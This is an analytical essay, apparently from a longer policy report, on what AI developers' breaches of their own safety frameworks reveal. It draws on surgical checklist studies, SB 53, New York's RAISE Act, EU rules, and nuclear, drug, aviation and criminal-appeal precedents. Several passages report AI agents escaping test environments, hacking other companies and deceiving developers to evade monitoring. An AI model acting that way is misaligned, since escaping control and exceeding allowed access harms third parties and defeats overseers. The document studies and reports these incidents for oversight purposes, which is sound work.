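BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports Peter Madsen's finding that NASA recorded near misses better, and used them more to improve its operations, when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. The shuttle Columbia, lost in 2003 after foam struck its wing, launched when NASA was recording few near misses. Madsen's finding is a correlation within one agency, but it is a reason to ask how a developer's leaders responded to a harmless breach. If they investigated it as though it had caused harm, the next bypass is less likely.

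### Checklists and hospital scores

Thousands of hospitals have records of both the steps they followed and the patients who died, a much larger sample than spaceflight can provide. Studies of new checklists test whether adding required steps prevents harm, which bears on c. Comparisons between hospitals test whether skipped steps predict worse results, which is closer to d.

The best-known checklist study is very encouraging. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) followed eight hospitals in eight countries as each introduced a 19-item list for surgical teams to go through at set points in an operation. The items included checks such as confirming the patient's identity before the first cut. The study compared 3,733 patients treated before the change with 3,955 treated after. The death rate fell from 1.5%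 to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%.

The study had no control group, and the staff knew that researchers were watching them. It is also odd that deaths fell so much when only 57% of patients, up from 34%, received all six of the basic safety measures that the researchers tracked. The checklist may have helped mostly by getting surgical teams to talk to each other.

The effect was much smaller when a whole health system adopted checklists. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 100,000 operations in the three months before 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with a similar number in the three months after. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Chance could explain both changes. The results are consistent with a cut of up to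 about 20% in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues found.

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in almost every operation. In an editorial published with the study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the checklist had probably failed because many teams weren't really using it. If Leape was right, a hospital that only fills in the checklist can look the same from outside as one that does the checks. The same could be true of AI developers, in which case outsiders would learn very little from the absence of a breach.

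*Effects of the Introduction of the WHO "Surgical Safety Checklist" on In-Hospital Mortality* (van Klei, Hoff and colleagues, 2012) comes closer to testing whether skipped steps predict harm. It analysed records of 25,513 patients at one Dutch university hospital. When staff completed the whole checklist, the odds of death were less than half what they had been before the hospital introduced it, but the odds hadn't clearly changed when staff completed only part of the list or none of it. Some of this difference may arise because staff are more likely to skip a checklist in an emergency, when the patient is more likely to die anyway. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but this may not have removed all of the bias.

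The link is much weaker in comparisons between hospitals. *Relationship Between Medicare's Hospital Compare Performance Measures and Mortality Rates* (Werner and Bradlow, 2006) covers 3,657 American hospitals and ten recommended steps, such as giving aspirin to a heart attack patient on arrival. Among heart attack patients, hospitals at the 75th percentile for following the steps had 30-day death rates 0.6 percentage points lower than hospitals at the 25th, or six fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. For heart failure and pneumonia, the gaps were between 0.1 and 0.5 points, depending on when the researchers counted deaths. Some of these treatments save lives directly, so the scores are an even weaker sign of how careful a hospital is in general.

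*Hospital Quality for Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Bradley, Herrin and colleagues, 2006) tested something close to the Mythos critic's claim about easy and hard steps. Across 962 hospitals, those that reliably gave one recommended heart drug tended to give the others too, with correlations of at least 0.4. The drug scores were less closely related to how fast a hospital reopened a blocked artery, a harder job that requires a coordinated team to work quickly. All the measures together explained only 6% of the variation between hospitals in 30-day death rates. Some of that variation was chance, so even a perfect measure of carefulness wouldn't have explained all of it.

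If AI developers resemble hospitals, a missed routine step predicts other missed routine steps, but it predicts missed hard steps less well and the amount of harm that follows only slightly. So d is probably well below 25 points for something like a late document. This may not apply to an executive who overrules a failed test, since none of these hospital scores measured anything like that.

Even a small d may be enough for the bypass to outweigh the current model. In the example, d has to be more than about half a point if danger doubles, or about 18 points if danger stays flat. The hospital evidence gives no reason to expect a d as large as 18 points from a missed routine step. So the disagreement about harmless breaches depends more on how fast release risk is growing than on the psychology of organisations.

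Capability has grown quickly. OpenAI rated its models below High for hacking until February 2026, and by September it was releasing one it rated Critical. But it strengthened its safeguards at the same time, so release risk has probably grown more slowly than capability, though nobody knows by how much.

### OpenAI from February to August 2026

Events at OpenAI in 2026 seem at first to demonstrate the whole argument. In February, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that, as Nolan reported, critics believed its framework required. In July, it disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test and attacked another company. In August, it paused some of its training.

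Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, connected the first two events in an interview with Fortune. In February, OpenAI had defended itself by saying that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but the models involved in July reportedly worked independently for days. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now, since even OpenAI's narrower reading of its rule seemed to require them. His criticism of OpenAI's position in July is fair, and it shows that an excuse based on a model's limits can soon stop applying, in this case after about five months.

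The safeguards in dispute might not have prevented the attack. They were for large-scale use of a model inside the company, but the July incident began in a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI could have satisfied its critics in February and still left the test unmonitored. But building those safeguards might have led staff to notice the gap, and outsiders can't tell which outcome is more likely.

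ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed hacks that their models carried out on their own. Those models already had internet access, which the companies had given them deliberately or by mistake, so only OpenAI's model had broken out of a closed test. To show that breaches of safety rules predict incidents, we would need to know whether developers that follow their rules have fewer incidents. Three companies are too few to answer that, and Anthropic had a disputed rule breach of its own that spring.

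The August pause is evidence in OpenAI's favour. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking abilities in its unreleased Astra model. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Astra had not been involved in the July attack, so OpenAI was acting on a test result, as safety frameworks are meant to ensure. On 18 August OpenAI said that it had also stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, citing both the attack and the Astra results. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A careless developer would be reluctant to use that much, but might do so anyway during a public scandal.

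The invented developers from earlier can illustrate how much these events should change our estimate. After one breach, the probability that a developer was careless was 71%. If careless developers are twice as likely as careful ones to have an incident like July's, that incident raises the probability to 83%. If careful developers are twice as likely as careless ones to respond with a costly pause, the pause lowers it to 71% again. On these assumptions, someone who followed OpenAI all summer would end up with the same estimate they had in February.

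TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denies this and says that the leaders responsible for each type of risk all report to its head of safety. The article points out that moving this work into other teams might weaken it, because no single team would be responsible for the overall assessment, or might improve it by bringing the analysts closer to the engineers. Either way, OpenAI's record under the old arrangement is a less reliable guide to what it will do under the new one.

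A better test of OpenAI's habits is whether it kept to a condition it set for itself. In August it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had done smaller experiments, checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence that its models behave as intended. To find out, outsiders would need to know when the run started and what evidence OpenAI had by then.

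## When a developer's own rules bind it, and whether enforcing them backfires

A bypass can matter as evidence about the released model or later models. Many people think it matters even when it predicts no harm. Suppose a developer skips a required test, outside researchers later show that the model was harmless, and the developer makes the test impossible to skip again. The breach no longer gives anyone reason to expect harm, but the developer could still owe California up to $1 million.

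### Why a harmless breach can still be wrong

Other people act on a developer's promises. Companies promised governments in Seoul that they would write safety frameworks, and lawmakers then built on that promise. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, lists the voluntary frameworks among its findings as an industry best practice, and its central requirement is that developers publish one and follow it. According to Gallagher, lawmakers had to work with the industry's existing approach to get anything passed. If a company's promise helped persuade lawmakers to accept a milder law, the public loses something when the company breaks that promise, even if the model does no damage.

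People rely on some promises more than others. Hardly anyone could have relied on xAI's honesty limit, which was about a week old when xAI released a model that failed it. Anthropic had been publishing its framework for two and a half years when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, so customers, employees and legislators had plenty of time to take the framework into account.

Outsiders also can't check a model for themselves. They can rarely test a version without its refusals, and even government testers may get only a few days. But they can sometimes check whether the developer did what it said it would do. A developer that skips a test because its staff feel sure of the result may well be right, but it has replaced the evidence it promised with a judgement that nobody else can examine.

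A safety rule is most useful when the company would rather ignore it. If the company follows the rule only when the model looks safe anyway, the rule never changes a decision. Rewriting the rule when it becomes inconvenient has much the same effect as ignoring it. Someone who makes a promise to a friend normally needs the friend's agreement to get out of it, but a company can revise its framework without asking anyone who relied on it.

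In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, its fourth level of safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 the newsletter Obsolete reported that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without fully defining ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did give capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the current policy lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" the company had also originally promised.

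A spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time. The chief executive and another officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with a trust that Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable. That is a proper procedure, but outsiders who relied on the old promise have no say in it. They would also have had trouble noticing the change, because Anthropic left it out of its main list of revisions and showed it only in a marked-up PDF. Anthropic may not have broken even the 2023 promise, since it hadn't decided whether Opus 4 crossed the ASL-3 threshold and was applying the protections as a precaution.

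These reasons count for less when the breach was an honest mistake. The WizardLM team forgot a rule rather than treating it as optional.

### What each law punishes

Several laws now make promises like these legally binding or punish companies for misleading people about them. Some penalize a developer for breaking its promises, and European law can also penalize it for the danger its model poses.

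| Law | What it punishes | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The breach | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The breach | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| The EU's AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Both | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| State laws on deceptive business practices | The breach, if it made the company's statements misleading | $2,500 per violation in California, $10,000 in Florida |

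SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the internal use of its models. The law doesn't set the thresholds or say how strong the safeguards must be. The penalty for breaking the framework depends on the violation's severity, so a harmless breach is still punishable but should carry a smaller penalty.

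A developer that follows its own framework can release a dangerous model without breaking any rule in SB 53. The law firm CMS notes in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that the law doesn't explicitly ban releasing a model that carries catastrophic risks. It only requires the developer to review its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release the model.

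Even the duty to report incidents is narrow. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported any of these harms from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could dispute whether that describes a hacking test that got out of control.

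SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Google's first answer about Deep Think is the kind of statement this ban covers, though Google could claim the exception. A developer that breaks its framework by honest mistake has no such exception, though its penalty might be small.

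SB 53 defines deployment more precisely than some of the frameworks it enforces. The dispute over Mythos arose because Anthropic's policy used the words "publicly deploy" without defining them. Under SB 53, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it deploys the model. Whether giving launch partners access to Mythos counted as deployment depends on whether they were mainly using it or mainly testing it.

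New York copied most of California's law. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, contains the same duty to publish a framework and comply with it, but requires developers to describe their approach "in detail". Developers must also report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days from discovery in California. The 72 hours start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, whereas Anthropic's own 30-day rule for internal models let the company decide when the 30 days started.

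The European rules come closest to punishing developers for the danger of a model. Developers can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. CMS explains that a signatory must finish a full risk assessment two weeks before putting a model on the European market, and may release the model only if its systemic risk is acceptable. A developer could therefore break the rules by releasing a dangerous model or by failing to assess a safe one. But someone has to decide what risk is acceptable, and Gallagher argues that the Code, like the American laws, leaves companies to decide the substance of their rules and to check their own compliance.

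Deception law is much older and doesn't depend on safety frameworks. It applies when a business misleads people, so a broken promise matters if it makes the company's statements false. xAI's breach would be harder to punish under deception law than it would have been under SB 53, which wasn't yet in force. xAI could argue that it hid nothing because it published the failing score, although its framework had led readers to expect that it wouldn't release such a model. Under SB 53, publishing the score would be no defence to breaking the rule.

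### Where enforcement stands

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control while failing "to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing and missed signs, weeks before the attack, that they had escaped.

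In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesman said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. California's allegations are unproven.

California's complaint against OpenAI bears on how much outsiders can check. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

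Bonta may have preferred the older laws because they allow more remedies. SB 53 provides only civil penalties for breaking a framework, while this suit asks the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it repay money and take any profits from the alleged violations. The fines under the older laws are only $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Matching one maximum penalty under SB 53 would take 400 violations, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. SB 53 could still become relevant, because the unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice.

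In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. Bonta's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. The suit came nine months later, after OpenAI's models had attacked another company. Prosecutors with limited staff may wait for an incident even when the law punishes breaches that cause no harm.

Other states have also relied on older laws. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June for deceptive practices, negligence and several other wrongs related to ChatGPT. After the Hugging Face attack, fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. New York has not started enforcing its RAISE Act yet. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates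 AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state announced a dedicated enforcement team on 17 November.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating too. The agency confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and it reportedly asked for documents on incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). An investigation doesn't establish that either company deceived anyone.

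Reuters summarised a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. TNW's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, which could be an obstacle to the investigations. CMS notes that the exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions. The companies would presumably reply that they didn't intend to test their models on other people's computers.

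### The incentive to promise less

If governments punish companies for breaking their own rules, companies have a reason to write vague rules that are hard to break. For example, a developer that promises to keep its model's dishonesty rate below 50% can be fined when the model scores 71.9%. It could avoid the fine by promising only to "consider honesty as appropriate", even if its model lied more often. In August 2026, TechCrunch reported one lawyer's warning about specific promises.

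Anthropic's response to SB 53 is the best example so far. The company endorsed the bill, and in Gallagher's view its Responsible Scaling Policy was at the time the most demanding safety framework in the industry. But just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it. Gallagher describes it as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic kept its detailed commitments in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Gallagher considers outside the law's reach.

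Separating the two is defensible. A detailed policy that changes often will contain drafting mistakes, and the undefined word "public" may have been one. If every such mistake could lead to a penalty, with no exception for good faith, Anthropic might have cut the detail. If the detailed policy stays as a voluntary document, outsiders can at least read it and complain when Anthropic departs from it.

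The voluntary policy also has some legal consequences. SB 53 bans a developer from making misleading statements, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic told the public that it was following the Responsible Scaling Policy while knowingly ignoring it, the state could probably take action. Openly announcing a departure from the policy would be much safer legally.

In February 2026 Anthropic also weakened the voluntary policy, dropping in version 3.0 the commitment to pause development if the company couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher quotes two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard these policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors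 in expensive training runs wouldn't accept the loss of returns.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. Under the old rules, finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced a very costly slowdown. He wrote that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but he doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result.

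Even so, this kind of pressure could make a strict rule undermine the tests it depends on. In the earlier invented example, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to 1.2%. If staff under pressure explain away half of all the flags, a pass lowers it only to 3.2%. Adding a fine to the slowdown wouldn't help unless the fine was for hiding a result rather than finding one.

Anthropic's compliance document is good evidence for the objection that legal liability encourages vague promises, because Anthropic wrote it to comply with the law and left its fuller commitments elsewhere. The removal of the pause commitment is weaker evidence, because Anthropic removed it from a voluntary policy and the reasons it gave, competition and distorted testing, would exist without SB 53.

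The maximum fine is also too small to explain much, so a company that writes vaguely is probably trying to avoid an investigation more than the fine. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, that Anthropic's revenue for that quarter was $17 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. An investigation can do far more damage than the fine through legal fees, lost executive time and bad publicity. Anthropic said that the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how the company designs its models.

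Frameworks were already vague before anyone could enforce them, so enforcement didn't cause the vagueness, though it may make it worse. Stelling and colleagues published their scores for twelve frameworks in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, and the median was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

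A developer's record of following such a framework is therefore weak evidence of how safe its models are. If the framework says that the company may consider a pause, the company can comply by briefly considering one and then continuing. Stelling and colleagues graded documents rather than conduct, so a developer with a poor score may be more careful than its framework requires. But compliance wouldn't show this, because a careless developer could comply just as easily.

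### Minimum standards, audits and notice

Minimum standards would take away much of the advantage of promising less, because a company couldn't go below them. Stelling and colleagues offer a possible starting point: a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest for governance, where the combined best practices score 75% and the median is 20%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Other industries already do both, so regulators could require them without settling how to measure a model's hacking ability.

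Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, thinks SB 53's flexibility may be a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical details but doesn't want the regulated companies to write them either. Accounting offers a model, in which an expert nonprofit board writes the rules for American companies and a federal regulator oversees the board.

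New York may be able to go further than California without passing another law. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, explain that the act gives a new state office the power to make rules. But the state has already softened the law once. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

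Outside auditors could check whether a developer follows its rules. An earlier version of SB 53 required audits, but only from 2030, because the California State Assembly wanted to give a new auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits. During the same negotiations, the California Legislature reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception for misleading statements.

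Audits may now come through a voluntary agreement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September. The companies will have to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls, which will set out what the auditors should check, are due on 31 January 2027.

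That order matters because an audit is only as demanding as the standard it applies. Gallagher thinks Anthropic designed its Frontier Compliance Framework to be easy to pass, and expects that an auditor would probably find the company in compliance. But even with a weak standard, an auditor could establish some facts that outsiders can't, such as when Google finished testing Deep Think or whether xAI ever measured how often Grok Code Fast 1 answered restricted biology questions. An auditor that also reviewed capability judgements might reduce the pressure Karnofsky described, provided its fee didn't depend on giving the answer the developer wanted.

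The law could also require companies to announce changes before making them. Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. It could therefore weaken a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later. Requiring 30 days' notice before weakening a rule would prevent a company from rewriting it to fit a model it was about to release. Anthropic published version 3.1 of its framework five days before announcing Mythos. If that version counted as weakening a rule, it would have come too late to apply to that release.

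Advance notice has a drawback, since a company that discovers a rule is useless or harmful would have to follow it for another month. An exception for urgent safety reasons could cover the worst cases, and companies could still strengthen their rules immediately. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment openly, so notice wouldn't have saved it, but would have given the people who relied on it a month to object while it was still in force.

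## How other regulated industries weigh a broken procedure against the danger it caused

California's SB 53 ties the fine for breaking a safety framework to the severity of the violation, but doesn't specify how to measure severity when nobody was hurt. Older regulators and courts have answered this question in different ways. American nuclear inspectors mostly grade a breach by the danger it added, while drug law condemns a medicine for almost any breach of the manufacturing rules. Aviation law requires an aircraft both to match its approved design and to be safe. Criminal appeal courts forgive most errors but automatically reverse a conviction for a few.

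### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees American power reactors. When its inspectors find that a plant made a mistake, the NRC usually starts by estimating how much the mistake raised the plant's core damage frequency, which is roughly the chance per year that the reactor core will overheat badly enough to cause damage. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) sorts the results into four colours.

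| Colour | Added chance of core damage per year | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in a million | Very low |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Low |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Moderate |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | High |

The colour depends partly on how long the problem lasted. Suppose, with invented figures, that a badly written maintenance procedure leaves a backup pump broken, and that running without the pump for a year would add 6 in 100,000 to the chance of core damage. A full year without the pump would be a Yellow finding. If the plant repairs the pump after a month, the mistake adds 5 in a million, which is White. If the repair comes after three days, the mistake adds about 1 in 2 million, which is Green. The NRC is grading the bad procedure, so a pump that broke through no fault of the plant's wouldn't get a colour.

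A Green finding normally brings no fine, though the plant still has to fix the problem. Inspectors can also stop evaluating an issue when it's unclear whether a requirement applied, finding out would take too much work, and the issue would be Green at worst. An AI regulator with the same power might have dropped the argument over whether Anthropic's launch partners for Mythos were "public".

Under its enforcement policy, the NRC (2025) grades three main kinds of violation differently: those that did actual harm, those that were wilful, and those that may have hindered its oversight. It gives each a severity level from IV up to I, the most serious, and can fine the plant. "Wilful" covers careless disregard of a rule as well as deliberate violation. Wilful violations matter to the NRC because its system depends on plants "acting with integrity and communicating with candor". Even accidental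 reporting failures matter, because the NRC uses plants' records to monitor whether they are following the rules.

One case that went through both tracks began in November 2015, when operators were restarting a reactor at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee after a maintenance outage. To stay on schedule, they kept heating it while the normal system for removing excess coolant was out of service. The water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls coolant pressure, rose uncontrollably from 45% to 79% in 80 minutes. The operators regained control by doing a procedure's steps in the wrong order, and they left the event out of their logs. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2020) concluded that the plant's violations had caused no actual consequences but could have been significant in other circumstances, and it proposed fines of $903,471.

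One of those fines was for a change that a manager made to a start-up instruction two days before the water rose. The change let operators continue without waiting for the coolant to reach a set temperature. The manager classed it as a minor edit, which needs less review, and then acted as both its reviewer and its final approver. The NRC at first considered this deliberate misconduct, rated it Level III and proposed a $300,000 fine. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which runs the plant, replied that the manager had believed the change followed procedure. In its *Evaluation of Violations After TVA Response*, the NRC agreed that it didn't have enough evidence of deliberate misconduct. Without that evidence, it moved the violation to the risk track, where it was Green and carried no fine.

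The NRC treated obstruction separately from intent when it reassessed the missing log entries. It stopped calling them wilful too, but kept them at Level III because they had hampered its review. It didn't fine TVA for them because TVA had taken corrective action. The shift manager on duty had told investigators that nobody had raised concerns about the start-up, when the operators had objected to going ahead. The NRC rated this at the more serious Level II, and TVA didn't contest it. The NRC's *Revised Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2021) left only one fine, $303,471 for misleading the regulator.

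The NRC also found a wider problem at Watts Bar, where many operators reported that managers expected them to prove an operation was forbidden or unsafe before they could stop or delay it. This resembles the burden of proof that Miles Brundage feared OpenAI was adopting.

Regulators can still fine a company more for danger than for dishonesty. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, staff let leaking coolant corrode the lid of the reactor vessel and wilfully gave the NRC incomplete and inaccurate information about its condition. The NRC rated the finding Red, its most serious level. Its *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005) proposed $5 million for running the reactor with the leak and $450,000 for four wilful violations. The law widened this gap, because the NRC could count the leak as a new violation every day but capped each of the others at a single day's maximum.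 The inaccurate information also helped prolong the danger, because the NRC would have shut the plant down if it had known about the leak.

Fines for wilful violations are uncommon. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026), the NRC proposed civil penalties in 12 cases in 2025, two of which involved wilfulness. Crowell (2025) wants danger to count for more, and wrote in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-24-0009* that the NRC and the companies it regulates are better served when a violation's severity rating more closely matches the underlying risk. The NRC (2026) revised its enforcement policy in February, but its summary of the changes doesn't mention removing the separate track.

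### Medicines

American drug law is much stricter about process. Under Title 21 of the U.S. Code, a drug counts as adulterated if the factory's methods or controls don't follow current good manufacturing practice. The Code of Federal Regulations (2002) applies this label to drugs made in violation of any of its manufacturing rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains that a drug adulterated in this sense doesn't necessarily have anything wrong with it.

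The rule makes sense because nobody can test every dose, and a well-controlled factory provides evidence about the doses that nobody tested. Testing a tablet usually destroys it, so a manufacturer tests a small sample and sells the rest. Suppose it tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million, and 1 tablet in 1,000 is contaminated. The batch contains 2,000 bad tablets, but the sample has a 90% chance of containing none of them. The manufacturer would have to test about 3,000 tablets to have a 95% chance of finding one, and even then the laboratory would find only the contaminants it was looking for.

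Since 2012, a drug has also counted as adulterated if the factory's operator delays, denies or limits an inspection, so a company can't protect the drug's legal status by keeping inspectors away from the evidence.

The FDA usually advises people not to stop taking a medicine just because its maker broke the manufacturing rules, since stopping treatment may be the bigger danger. Doctors can therefore keep prescribing a drug even when the way it was made violated the law.

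Unlike tablets in a batch, copies of an AI model are identical, and testing one doesn't use it up. OctoAI had WizardLM-2 tested after Microsoft withdrew it, and the results applied to every unmodified copy. But testers can still only sample the ways people use a model. OctoAI's comparison used about 9,900 prompts. If a model gave dangerous help in response to 1 in 100,000 requests of the kind tested, a random sample of that size would have a 91% chance of missing the problem. A service that handled a billion such requests would give about 10,000 dangerous answers.

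Testers who look for weak points do better than random sampling, but they can't try everything either. Knowing how the developer trained the model can help cover some of what they miss. For example, if the developer removed hazardous material from the training data, that is some evidence of how the model would answer questions nobody thought to ask.

### Aircraft

Federal law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify an aircraft as airworthy only if it conforms to its approved design and is in condition for safe operation. An aircraft built to its design does not qualify if its wing has since cracked, and neither does one repaired with an unapproved bolt, even if the bolt is stronger than the original.

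The bolt matters because manufacturers can't test every aircraft to the point of failure. They load a few test wings far beyond normal limits, and the regulator approves the design based on evidence like this. That evidence applies to later aircraft only if they are built the same way. An inspector can see that the new bolt is tight but can't see how it will hold up after 30,000 flights.

An aircraft can match its approved design and still be unsafe. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. At the time, investigators were focusing on flight-control software that was part of the approved design. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to affect other aircraft of the same design, it can order changes to all of them, whether or not anyone broke a rule.

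Aviation law also has a version of the documented exception. An owner can apply for a special flight permit for an aircraft that doesn't meet the airworthiness requirements but can fly safely, for instance to take it to a repair base. The owner has to apply before the flight, someone outside the company decides, and the FAA can attach conditions.

OpenAI and Google each cited tests of an earlier version when they released o1 and the updated Deep Think, which raises the same problem as the bolt. Under aviation's approach, even if the later version was probably fine, each company would have to show that the changes didn't affect the test results, or test again. Aviation's requirement that the aircraft be safe, if applied to AI, would also cover a dangerous model whose developer followed every procedure, which SB 53 doesn't.

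### Criminal appeals

Appeal courts often decide whether a broken procedure should undo a result that may be correct. In *Chapman v. California* (1967), a prosecutor had repeatedly told the jury that the defendants' refusal to testify suggested guilt, which violated their right to remain silent. The US Supreme Court decided that a conviction can stand despite a constitutional error if the prosecution proves beyond a reasonable doubt that the error was harmless. The prosecution couldn't prove this, so the Court reversed the convictions.

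In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the Court explained why some errors don't get this treatment. Most errors are trial errors, which happen while the lawyers are presenting the case, so judges can weigh them against the rest of the evidence. Oreste Fulminante had confessed to a fellow prisoner, a paid informant who had offered him protection from other inmates. The Court ruled that even a coerced confession could be harmless, but that this one wasn't.

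Structural errors affect the whole trial. The Court's examples included a biased judge and a defendant who had no lawyer at all. Courts generally reverse a conviction after a structural error without asking whether the jury would have convicted anyway, because they can't tell what a fair trial would have produced.

Even a structural error doesn't always lead to a new trial. In *Weaver v. Massachusetts* (2017), the trial court had closed the courtroom to the public during jury selection, which is normally a structural error. Weaver's lawyer said nothing at the time, and Weaver argued years later that the lawyer had been ineffective for failing to object. The Supreme Court refused a new trial because Weaver hadn't shown that the closure affected the verdict or made the trial fundamentally unfair.

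The missed toxicity test for WizardLM-2 resembles a trial error, because others could run a similar test later and see roughly what the original would have found. Under the *Chapman* rule, Microsoft would have to prove the omission was harmless, and OctoAI's results would help.

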